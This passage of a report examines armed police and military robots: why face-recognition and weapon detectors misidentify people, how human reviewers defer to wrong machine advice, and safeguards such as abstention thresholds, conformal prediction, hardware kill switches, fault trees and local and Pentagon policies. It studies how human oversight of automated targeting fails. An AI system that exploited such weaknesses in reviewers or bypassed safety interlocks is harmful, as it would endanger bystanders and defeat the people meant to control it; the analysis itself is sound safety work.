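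But resemblance as the software measures it only partly explains the reviewers' errors. In the strictest band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on the same facial features as people do, and so make mistakes on the same pairs. Chance may also have played a part, because each algorithm contributed only three pairs to a band, and one pair of people who look almost identical could account for much of the difference.

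Police should still prefer the strict threshold, because the drop in false matches far outweighs the weaker review. In ten million comparisons between different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who performed like those in the study would accept nearly 900 of them. At a rate of one in 100,000, there would be 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept between 20 and 30.

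Reviewers in actual use might do better or worse than those in the study. They would see some easier pairs, since the study used the hardest false matches in each band. But they would also see poorer pictures, and a larger gallery would contain closer look-alikes.

### How much an approval adds

A reviewer's approval is evidence with a likelihood ratio, like each of the USS Vincennes's 16 grounds for firing. In the strictest band, reviewers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that a match is right by 0.67/0.21, or about 3.2. In the loosest band, it multiplies them by about 7.9.

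In Western Australia's face-recognition trial, 97% of the alerts were correct. If a reviewer's approval multiplied the odds that an alert was correct by 3.2, 99% of the approved alerts would be correct, though reviewers would also reject a third of the correct alerts. If a robot looked only for very rare fugitives and 97% of its alerts were false, the same review would raise the chance that an alert was correct from 3% to about 9%, so about nine in ten approved targets would still be the wrong person.

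The true factor may be somewhat higher, because the study used the lowest-scoring true matches, and reviewers would probably recognise more of the ordinary ones. It could be lower if the reviewer sees the machine's result before answering.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by approving a shot at a man the software has misidentified. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

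Experiments with faces have found automation bias for years. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or two different people. People judged the pairs less accurately when the label was wrong.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested how time pressure affects human review. Its 129 participants judged whether 78 pairs of faces matched, with each pair shown for two, five or ten seconds. For each pair, they gave an initial answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

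Seeing the system's verdict reduced participants' error rate across all pairs from 34.7% to 21.1%, but it made them less accurate on the six pairs that the system got wrong.

| Viewing time | Correct final answers, all pairs | Pairs on which participants changed their answer | Fall in correct answers when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
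| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The last column shows the relative fall from the first answer to the final one. People relied more on the system when they had less time, but the experiment did not establish that they accepted more of its errors. With only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, the differences in that column could be due to chance.

Participants were more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer when they were unsure of their own. They did so on 33% of the pairs where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt sure. A reviewer looking at a blurred face from a robot's camera would often be guessing.

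People can follow advice about killing even when it is worthless. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone-strike experiments with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw eight images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians and displayed for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its advice, and the participant made a final identification and chose whether to fire a missile.

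The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

The task tested memory and didn't allow a second look, so these percentages don't carry over to an operator watching live video. Participants also got no feedback that could have shown them the robot was unreliable. They took the simulation seriously enough to be more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, but most still deferred to the robot.

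### Examiners, super-recognisers and soldiers

Trained reviewers may do better, but training doesn't make them reliable. In one test that Argueta and colleagues summarise, professional examiners compared a photograph with the eight most similar passport pictures from a gallery of over a million, and were correct about 70% of the time. Hua and colleagues add that some professionals who compare faces at work do no better than beginners.

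Police also use super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 of them with forensic examiners and face-recognition networks on a very difficult international test. All three groups achieved similarly high accuracy. But the super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and were biased towards answering "same person", while the examiners were slow and showed no bias towards either answer. The examiners' habits are safer for approving a shot, because a wrong "same person" answer could get a stranger killed.

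Military training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they were told was either an algorithm or a human analyst. In an earlier run of the experiment, 702 members of the public of similar age and education followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 9% of the easier trials. The cadets were less than half as likely to do so, according to Defense One (2026).

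The cadets were also much better at the task itself. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could see the right answer, rather than because their courses had taught them to question algorithms. Either explanation is a reason to choose reviewers who can do the job without the machine.

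Soldiers can also trust a machine too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion.

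This is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It does not show that they can tell which proposals are wrong, because someone who distrusts every recommendation will also reject the correct ones.

### The case for machine advice

One argument for machine advice is that people also make mistakes without it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person gets 10% to 30% of pairs wrong in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. People who were more sceptical of automation gained less from a face-recognition aid.

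Officers misjudge threats too. *Pulling away from the trigger* reports that, in laboratory research, police distinguished armed from unarmed suspects better than civilians did, yet took longer to decide about unarmed Black suspects than about unarmed White ones. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that accurate decisions were associated with looking in the right place. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect looked increasingly at the object in his hand. Software that enlarged the hand on an operator's screen might therefore help the operator without itself judging the threat.

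The results for face matching even suggest leaving the person out. Hua's simulated system was right 92.3% of the time, but people using it were right only 78.9% of the time because they overturned many of its correct answers. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the results of a system that made no errors on the test, and no participant matched its score.

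Average accuracy is the wrong measure of a safeguard. A participant who copied every verdict in Hua's experiment would have scored 92.3% and caught none of the system's errors, and an armed robot has a human reviewer to catch those errors. If the reviewer can only veto a shot, wrongly overturning a correct match makes the robot hold fire. That could be disastrous during a shooting, but in most police work officers can try something else.

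### What makes review useful

Reviewers should judge the raw image before they see the machine's result, but this alone isn't enough. Participants in both Hua's and Holbrook's experiments answered first, and wrong advice still changed many of their answers. Hua and colleagues cite better results from statistically combining separate human and machine judgements, which can be more accurate than either alone. A robot could apply this idea by locking in the reviewer's first answer and firing only if that answer matched the software's.

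Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they receive advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook's team did not test them on decisions to kill.

The reviewer's screen should also hide details unrelated to the face. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* warns that the severity of a crime or another expert's opinion may bias people who compare faces. The label "armed robber" could make a stranger look more like the wanted man.

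Adding a colleague helps only if the two people judge separately. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes flight crews who received wrong information. Crews who got it from automated cues followed it more often than crews with a paper checklist, and they talked less before deciding.

More time helps people match faces, but only up to a point. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people matched faces with about 60% accuracy after a fifth of a second and nearly 90% after two seconds, with no further gain from unlimited time. The reviewers in the Homeland Security study had no time limit and still accepted a fifth of the hardest false matches. Looking longer at two very similar faces reveals little, so extra minutes are most useful for a phone call or a record search.

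A heavy workload can use up the time reviewers have to catch errors. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that targeting software increases the speed and scale at which armies can generate targets. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors but the software produces ten times as many proposals with the same error rate, twice as many errors get through as would have with the original number of proposals and no reviewer.

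Information the machine did not use ought to help reviewers most. Edakoth and colleagues mention scars and tattoos, which a face algorithm may ignore. Baltimore County's safety staff had a short video when they recognised the snack bag. None of these experiments measured how much such evidence helps. Mueller's team tested showing people the similarity score as well as the verdict. The score did not make them more accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A score helps to show how sure the software is, but it adds no new evidence about the person.

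A reviewer also needs alternatives to the machine's proposal. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that software can narrow the choice until the reviewer never sees other options, and cites the reported brief checks of Lavender's list as an example. The operator of a police robot should be able to ask for another camera angle or order the robot to back away, as well as approve or refuse its proposal.

None of the studies tested whether people need to be able to refuse without penalty. Their participants had no commander demanding results and no career to protect. The case for protecting refusal is still strong. An officer who expects punishment for letting a gunman escape but not for approving a bad match has a reason to approve, even if the law requires human review.

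The evidence that feedback on past errors would help reviewers is indirect. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in training. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. So some people adjust their trust when they know a system's record, but this is different from learning which of their own approvals were wrong.

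Feedback matters more as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. In the Homeland Security study, three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, so reviewers had plenty of practice rejecting matches. But officers in Western Australia saw nine wrong alerts in four months. A police force could add known false matches to training, with the weapon disconnected, and then show reviewers which ones they had approved.

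## Engineering a robot that holds fire when it is unsure

Human reviewers miss some of a machine's errors, so engineers would also have to build an armed robot to hold fire when it is unsure. An invented encounter shows where they could do this. At nine in the evening, a patrol robot is standing at a festival gate when a man walks towards it, holding a dark object beside his hip. The face-recognition software returns a high similarity score between his face and a photograph of a man wanted for armed robbery, and the weapon detector returns a high score for "pistol". But the man is not on any watchlist, and the object is his phone.

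### Checking the picture first

The robot could reject a bad picture before it tries to match the face. *Face Image Quality Assessment*, a page about open-source software for this purpose, lists even lighting, focus, open eyes and a frontal pose among the qualities the software measures. Staff who take identity photographs can use the results to ask for a better photograph. The robot could likewise switch on a lamp and ask the person to face its camera.

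The software follows ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard that covers pictures that need an immediate response but sets no requirements for judging sequences of images (ISO/IEC, 2025). A robot filming a man as he walks gets a sequence, so its makers would have to decide which frame to use. They should pick the highest-quality frame rather than the one with the highest match score, because taking the highest of 50 scores gives a stranger 50 chances to pass the threshold.

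A sharp picture of a look-alike passes all these checks. The checks also apply only to faces, so the object in the man's hand needs a separate check. Designers could, for example, make the robot ignore any "pistol" less than 40 pixels long in the image.

### Turning doubt into "don't know"

Abstention means that the software gives no answer when its evidence is too weak. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe such a system as a classifier *h* and a confidence score *g*. For an input *x* and a threshold *τ*, the output is

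*h*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and otherwise no answer

If engineers have calibrated the score, they can set the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive a rule for the object detectors in self-driving cars. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a detection is real, and *λ* the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Ignoring the detection has an expected cost of *λp*, and acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The car should therefore act only if

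*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*)

A carmaker that would accept nine needless slowdowns to avoid missing one pedestrian would set the threshold at 0.10. For a robot that shoots, a false alarm is much worse than a miss. If its designers count a wrongful shot as 99 times as bad as holding fire when faced with a real gunman, *λ* is 1/99 and the threshold is 0.99. The same detector could alert a guard at a threshold of 0.10.

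But calibration doesn't help the software pick out its own mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot show that ordinary calibration rescales the scores but rarely changes their order. If the man's phone scores 0.97 and a real pistol 0.95, calibration might turn these into 0.70 and 0.60, but any threshold low enough to accept the pistol would also accept the phone. Combining several models or using more features of the picture helps more, because these methods can reorder the cases. Neither helps much when only a few pixels of the object are visible.

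### A face that is on no list

Almost no one at the gate is on the watchlist. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) noted in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that research on face identification had mostly assumed that everyone scanned would be in the gallery, the set of stored faces the software searches, and had tested only on those people. A system tested that way may have no reliable way to return "no match".

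Systems usually reject uncertain matches by requiring a score above a threshold, but a threshold set on good pictures works badly on poor ones. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*, found that with very low-resolution pictures, a fixed threshold accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery and still rejected almost all strangers. Missing matches is the safer error for an armed robot, as long as nobody lowers the threshold to recover them.

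Pangelinan and colleagues tested agreement among face matchers as an alternative. They searched booking photographs of Black men with ten matchers and accepted a result only if all ten ranked the same person first. The table gives their results for a gallery of 12,926 men with one photograph each.

| Search picture | Accepted when the man was in the gallery | Accepted when he was not |
|---|---|---|
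| Original quality | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| About 6 pixels between the eyes | 78.1% | 3.6% |
| About 5 pixels between the eyes | 27.7% | 1.9% |

On poor pictures, this rule was much more accurate overall than the fixed threshold. But accepting 5.7% of strangers would mean 570 false matches among 10,000 festival visitors, so a robot would need a strict threshold as well.

The ten matchers also had the same design and training photographs, and differed only in the random values from which training began. With the original pictures, any two of them picked the same wrong man in about 35% of searches for absent people. Some agreement is natural, because any matcher would rate a close look-alike as similar to the man sought. Still, agreement among these ten is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent matchers would be.

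### Objects the detector never learned

Abstention fails if the software assigns high confidence to something unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A common detection method, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those in the training data, rated a dog as less familiar than a picture of a known class only 53.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The network had learned only the features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs are much like cats in those features.

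A detector trained to distinguish pistols from empty hands could similarly learn to detect something dark in a closed fist. It might then label a torch, or the man's phone, as a pistol with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that larger models, combined models and training on examples of unfamiliar objects did not remove the basic problem. Checks for unfamiliar inputs are worth having because they catch some of them, but a scene that passes the checks may still be unfamiliar.

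Recognition software can make crude errors. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 video in which a military sensor company demonstrated software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that limits how often the system errs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as making no assumptions about the model and few about the data. The software returns the set of answers it cannot rule out, rather than a single answer. If the set for the man's object contains both "gun" and "harmless", or is empty, the robot holds fire.

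Engineers could set this up in four steps.

1. They collect cases that the detector has not trained on and whose true labels they know. These are the calibration cases, and here there are 99.
2. For each case they calculate *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the score that the detector gives to the true label. A high *s* means that the detector did badly.
3. They sort the values of *s* and take the *k*-th smallest as a cut-off. With *n* cases and a permitted error rate *α*, *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90.
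4. For each new object, the software calculates *s* for every possible label and puts the labels at or below the cut-off into the set.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.70, so any label scoring at least 0.30 enters the set. If the phone scores 0.60 for "gun" and 0.40 for "harmless", both labels enter and the robot holds fire. If it scores 0.85 and 0.15, only "gun" enters the set.

The guarantee follows from ranking the cases by *s*. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its *s* is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The condition that the cases are interchangeable in this way is called exchangeability.

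The 90% is an average, and the rate can be much lower for rare cases. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) applied the method to software that checks synthetic passport photographs and can accept, reject or ask for a retake. The sets contained the true label for about 90% of all photographs, but for only 37% of those with one type of fault. Calibrating faulty and acceptable photographs separately brought the average for every type of fault to between 89% and 92%.

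Harmless people at the gate need their own guarantee. Calibrating separately on harmless people would keep the share of them whose set contains only "gun" to at most *α*. At 10%, that still allows 1,000 of 10,000 unarmed visitors to get such a set. To limit the share to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration cases of harmless people. With fewer, the formula gives no finite cut-off for "harmless", so that label enters every set and the robot never fires.

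Requiring several guarantees at once has a similar effect. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova split the permitted error among 14 checks so that all of them would be correct at once, nearly every photograph needed a retake. Simpler abstention rules also produced fewer false alarms than separately calibrated conformal prediction at similar retake rates, so a system with a guarantee isn't necessarily the most accurate one available.

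The guarantee also does not apply to this particular man. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites a proof that no method can guarantee the same error rate for every kind of input without further assumptions about the data. The usual form of the method assumes that the true answer is one of the known labels. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) extends it to people the system has never seen, but the extension still requires exchangeability.

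### When the light goes

When a festival moves from afternoon to night, exchangeability no longer holds, because the new pictures don't resemble the calibration pictures. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on the road. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Recalibrating on night pictures brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

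It is hard to predict how much a change in the data will reduce the reliability of conformal prediction. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks in supply-chain data before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the prediction set contained the true answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks and did not distinguish the harmless changes from the severe ones.

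The mix of cases can also change while each kind of case looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when some diagnoses became more common. A detector calibrated on an ordinary street would have the same problem at a festival where visitors carry water pistols, because more harmless people would be holding something that resembles a gun.

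According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a statistical guarantee that holds under any change in the data must either assume something about the change or allow the system not to act. Engineers should therefore list the conditions in which they have calibrated the robot and cut power to its weapon in all others. The robot should measure those conditions with separate instruments, such as a light meter and a clock, because when Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone, their software could not reliably detect fog.

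### Separate questions, separate sources

Because identity and threat are separate questions, the weapon detector should run without access to the watchlist result. The robot can send a face match to the officers at the gate, but any decision to use force should depend on what the man is doing, such as pointing a weapon at someone.

A second source can correct the first only if it uses different data. Otherwise, the robot would count the same evidence twice. Another camera on the robot would film the same scene in the same darkness. A metal detector works in the dark, but it also reacts to phones. A guard beside the man could see the phone's lit screen.

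The robot's warrant records need expiry dates. Normally a court that withdraws a warrant sends out a cancellation, and a robot that misses it will go on treating the warrant as valid. If each record instead expires after, say, 24 hours unless the issuing court reconfirms it, a robot that loses its connection will still delete the record of a withdrawn warrant. It will also temporarily lose the records of some valid warrants, which officers will have to check by telephone. Expiry doesn't protect against a warrant that is current but mistaken, as Robert Dillon's was.

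### Arkin's ethical governor

The law may protect even a correctly identified target. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described a prototype "ethical governor" they had built with US Army funding. The governor is a program between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack.

The program first converts sensor reports and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a hospital". It then compares these with prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and with obligations to attack. The program permits force only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so the default is to hold fire. Finally, the program searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep expected civilian harm within a set limit.

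Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulation. When a drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, a rule protecting cultural sites blocked the attack. In another scenario, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Police could hardly accept a rule that allowed that risk to bystanders.

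The main objection to the governor is that it relies on the same perception as the rest of the machine. In both scenarios the drone had already identified its enemies correctly, and Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes accurate identification. If the detector at the festival labels the phone as a pistol, the governor receives "the man is armed" as input and applies its rules correctly to false information.

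The objection is weaker when a rule depends on other data. The cemetery rule depended on location, so it would have protected mourners even if the camera system misidentified them as soldiers. A police version could use a map and satellite positioning to forbid firing anywhere inside the festival grounds, regardless of the camera's output.

Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use his design. He also described sending reports to military lawyers for later review, in the hope of discouraging illegal attacks.

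### Safeguards outside the software

The surest way to prevent a robot from wrongly shooting someone is not to arm it. Robots can help police deal with armed suspects without shooting anyone. Isaacs and colleagues report that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used one in 2016 to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) report in *Robocops to the Rescue?* that Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, forbids customers to arm its robots. That rule depends on customers obeying it, because the robots are built to carry accessories.

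If police arm a robot, engineers can keep the weapon's power supply out of the computer's control. The current for the trigger would run through a switch that only an officer could close, with a key or a handset on its own radio channel. A software error could still produce a command to fire, but no current would reach the trigger while the switch was open. MIL-STD-1316, a US military standard, applies a similar principle to munitions, requiring a fuze to have at least two independent safety features against accidental arming. The switch would not protect a misidentified civilian if the officer closed it because the screen showed "armed robber".

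The switch should also open by itself when something fails. Engineers can use a relay that stays closed only while current holds it, so that a cut wire or a flat battery disarms the weapon. The officer's handset would send a signal every half second, and the relay would open after two missed signals. The weapon would then stay disarmed until the officer decided to arm it again. A gunman could disarm the weapon by jamming the radio, but police would then be no worse off than if they had brought an unarmed robot.

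The safe state depends on the type of robot. A robot on wheels can cut power to its weapon and stand still. A drone that shut off all its power would fall on the crowd, so it has to disarm and land.

People nearby also need a way to stop the robot. ISO 13850 sets out principles for emergency stops on machinery, such as the red buttons in factories. Someone in the line of fire can't reach a button on the robot, so the guards at the gate would need remote buttons. Pressing one should cut the trigger current directly, because failed software may not respond to a stop command. Each shot should also require fresh permission, or the robot could keep firing after a man has dropped what he was holding.

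Logs can help prevent a mistake from being repeated. For each decision, the robot should store the picture, the scores and thresholds, the records it used and their dates, the software version, and what the reviewer saw and pressed. The recordings from USS Vincennes let investigators establish that the airliner had been climbing. If the log includes every abstention and every proposal that a reviewer refused, engineers can also find out which objects confuse the detector before it hurts anyone. Police and the manufacturer should not be able to alter the log.

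### Hazard analysis and fault trees

Engineers choose among such safeguards by hazard analysis. They list the ways a machine could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each would be, and then reduce the worst risks. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, and MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, both rank removing a hazard, which here means not arming the robot, above adding guards, and guards above warnings and training for operators.

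Other standards cover particular parts of the problem. IEC 61508 covers safety functions that depend on electronics and software. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. In a police robot, an example would be software that mistakes a phone for a pistol while the camera works as designed. None of these standards was written for armed police robots, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, on personal care robots, explicitly excludes robots for military or police use.

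A fault tree, the subject of IEC 61025, starts from the harm and works back to its causes. If several causes must occur together, engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. If any one cause is enough, they use an OR gate and, for rare events, add the probabilities.

Suppose the festival robot can fire only after a face alert, a weapon alarm and a reviewer's approval. The rates below are illustrative and apply to each innocent passer-by.

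| Event | In good light | In darkness |
|---|---|---|
| False face alert | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| False weapon alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Reviewer misses the error | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Wrongful shot | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 million |

If the three events are independent, the robot shoots one innocent person per billion passers-by in good light. Darkness makes both the weapon alarm and the reviewer less reliable, which makes the risk 500 times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one condition makes several safeguards fail at once.

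If a fifth of the visitors arrive after dark, the overall risk is about one in 10 million. An engineer who averaged each safeguard's failure rate over day and night and then multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk at one in 27 million, because the calculation would ignore that the failures coincide. About 99% of the risk falls on visitors who arrive after dark, so disarming the robot at sunset would remove nearly all of it.

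A real tree would have more branches. If one more passer-by in 100,000 is correctly matched to a faulty record, and the other rates stay the same, the risk doubles. A short circuit in the trigger would add another branch and bypass every check on the man's face and hand.

Most of the safety in this example comes from the face alert, which has the least to do with whether the man is dangerous. A robot that needs a face alert before it fires can't stop a gunman who is on no list, even if he is shooting into the crowd. If the designers drop that requirement to let the robot stop him, an innocent person's risk of being shot rises to one in 10,000 in good light and one in 20 in darkness. At a daytime festival with 10,000 visitors, the robot would shoot about one innocent person.

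### Three million encounters

Only testing could show whether a real robot achieved such low rates. If the chance of a wrongful shot is *p* in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free encounters to bring this chance down to 5%:

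*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

To support a claim that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million encounters without an error, or about 4.7 million if one error occurs. For a rate below one in a billion, they would need three billion without an error. Western Australia's whole face-recognition trial covered only about 1.4 million faces.

The encounters must also resemble those the robot will face. If a fifth of the three million take place after dark, testers have 600,000 night encounters and can show only that the rate at night is below one in 200,000.

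Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. The figure for the face alert would need about 300,000 error-free trials to support it, the weapon alarm's 3,000 and the reviewer's 30. But multiplying the three results assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and testers can check that only by running them together, in the dark and in crowds.

Simulations can supply many rare cases, but only ones somebody has thought of. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for people. If that never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

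Police could collect the encounters safely by removing the weapon and recording each time the robot would have fired. At 10,000 visitors per festival, three million encounters would take 300 festivals. A force that covered 50 festivals a year would need six years, and a software update during that time would strictly require starting again.

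## Rules on who may authorise force: San Francisco, the Pentagon and the European Union

Lawmakers can intervene at different points between the camera image and the shot. San Francisco barred police robots from using deadly force in 2022. The US Defense Department allows weapons that select their own targets but requires testing and senior approval first. The European Union restricts the live face recognition that might be used to identify a target, and from December 2027 its law will generally require two people to confirm a match before police act on it.

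### San Francisco's reversal

California requires police to get approval from their local governing body for military-style equipment, which includes robots. In 2022 this led San Francisco police to write their first rules on when a robot could use force. Aaron Peskin, the city supervisor leading the review, added to the draft the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Mission Local (2022) reports that the police crossed it out and added a clause allowing robots to use deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other force option.

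The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved deadly force by eight votes to three on 29 November. According to KQED, the supervisors had required officers to try de-escalation or other kinds of force first. Only the police chief and two other senior officers could give permission. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) describes robots carrying explosive charges and says the department had no plans to fit them with guns.

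Police argued that they needed a last resort against mass killers. Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, reports that police cited the Dallas gunman and the man who killed 58 people from a Las Vegas hotel room in 2017. According to The Robot Report, Mayor London Breed's office argued that police should be allowed to use technology that can stop someone who is already hurting innocent people.

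Opponents expected the robots to cause unnecessary violence, especially against Black and Hispanic residents, whom police already shot at higher rates than white residents. Fifty-one organisations signed a letter of protest. On 6 December the board reversed its decision. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reports a unanimous vote, while Wynkoop's *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All* reports a vote of eight to three. The two articles may refer to different votes on the same day.

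San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) contains a rule that took effect in January 2023: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The rule applies to ground robots, which officers may still use in arrests and critical incidents. It does not mention less-lethal force. Police still follow this policy, according to San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 they used small throwable robots seven times to locate suspects, and nobody was hurt.

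The abandoned clause would have prevented some errors because it required an imminent danger to life. An old warrant or a face match would not have justified an explosion. But the clause didn't require anyone to check the report of danger against a separate source. A police chief at headquarters would have depended on what officers told him, much as the superior of the USS Vincennes's captain approved a shot without time to verify the target. The ban prevents a robot from killing someone even after an earlier error, but it doesn't correct that error, and police can still send armed officers because of it.

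### Oakland's shotgun and St Louis's drones

Police in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, considered arming a robot with a shotgun. Bomb squads fit robots with a PAN disruptor, which fires a blank shotgun shell or a jet of water to break up a suspected bomb. At a public meeting in September 2022, a member of a civilian oversight committee asked whether a live round would fit in the disruptor, and Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz said it would. He said the department had no plan to load one, but he resisted a written ban in case police needed the option later.

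The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) reports that the department wanted to allow robots armed with shotguns in "high-risk, high-threat" events. Committee member Jennifer Tu objected that these words had no definition. A vague condition is a particular problem when the first report can be wrong, because a cancelled gun alert still looks like a high-threat event to officers who haven't heard it was cancelled.

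The two sides agreed to ban offensive use of robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Daza-Quiroz said the department would keep looking into lethal options, but according to Carpenter, the police chief later dropped the idea. The hardware is still common, and San Francisco's police also own two PAN disruptors, so the written rule and the officers who load the device keep it from being used as a gun.

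St Louis's 2026 drone policy bars police from arming the drones, and from equipping them with face recognition unless the city's police board adopts a new policy. The board was due to vote in November, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday*. Jay Stanley of the ACLU welcomed parts of the policy but warned against running the recorded video through face recognition afterwards. A false match made that way could put an innocent person on a wanted list even though the drone had no such software.

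### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The department must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

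According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. Systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under human supervision are exempt. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was doing this kind of work, so the extra review would not necessarily catch a similar fault today. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when a military need is urgent.

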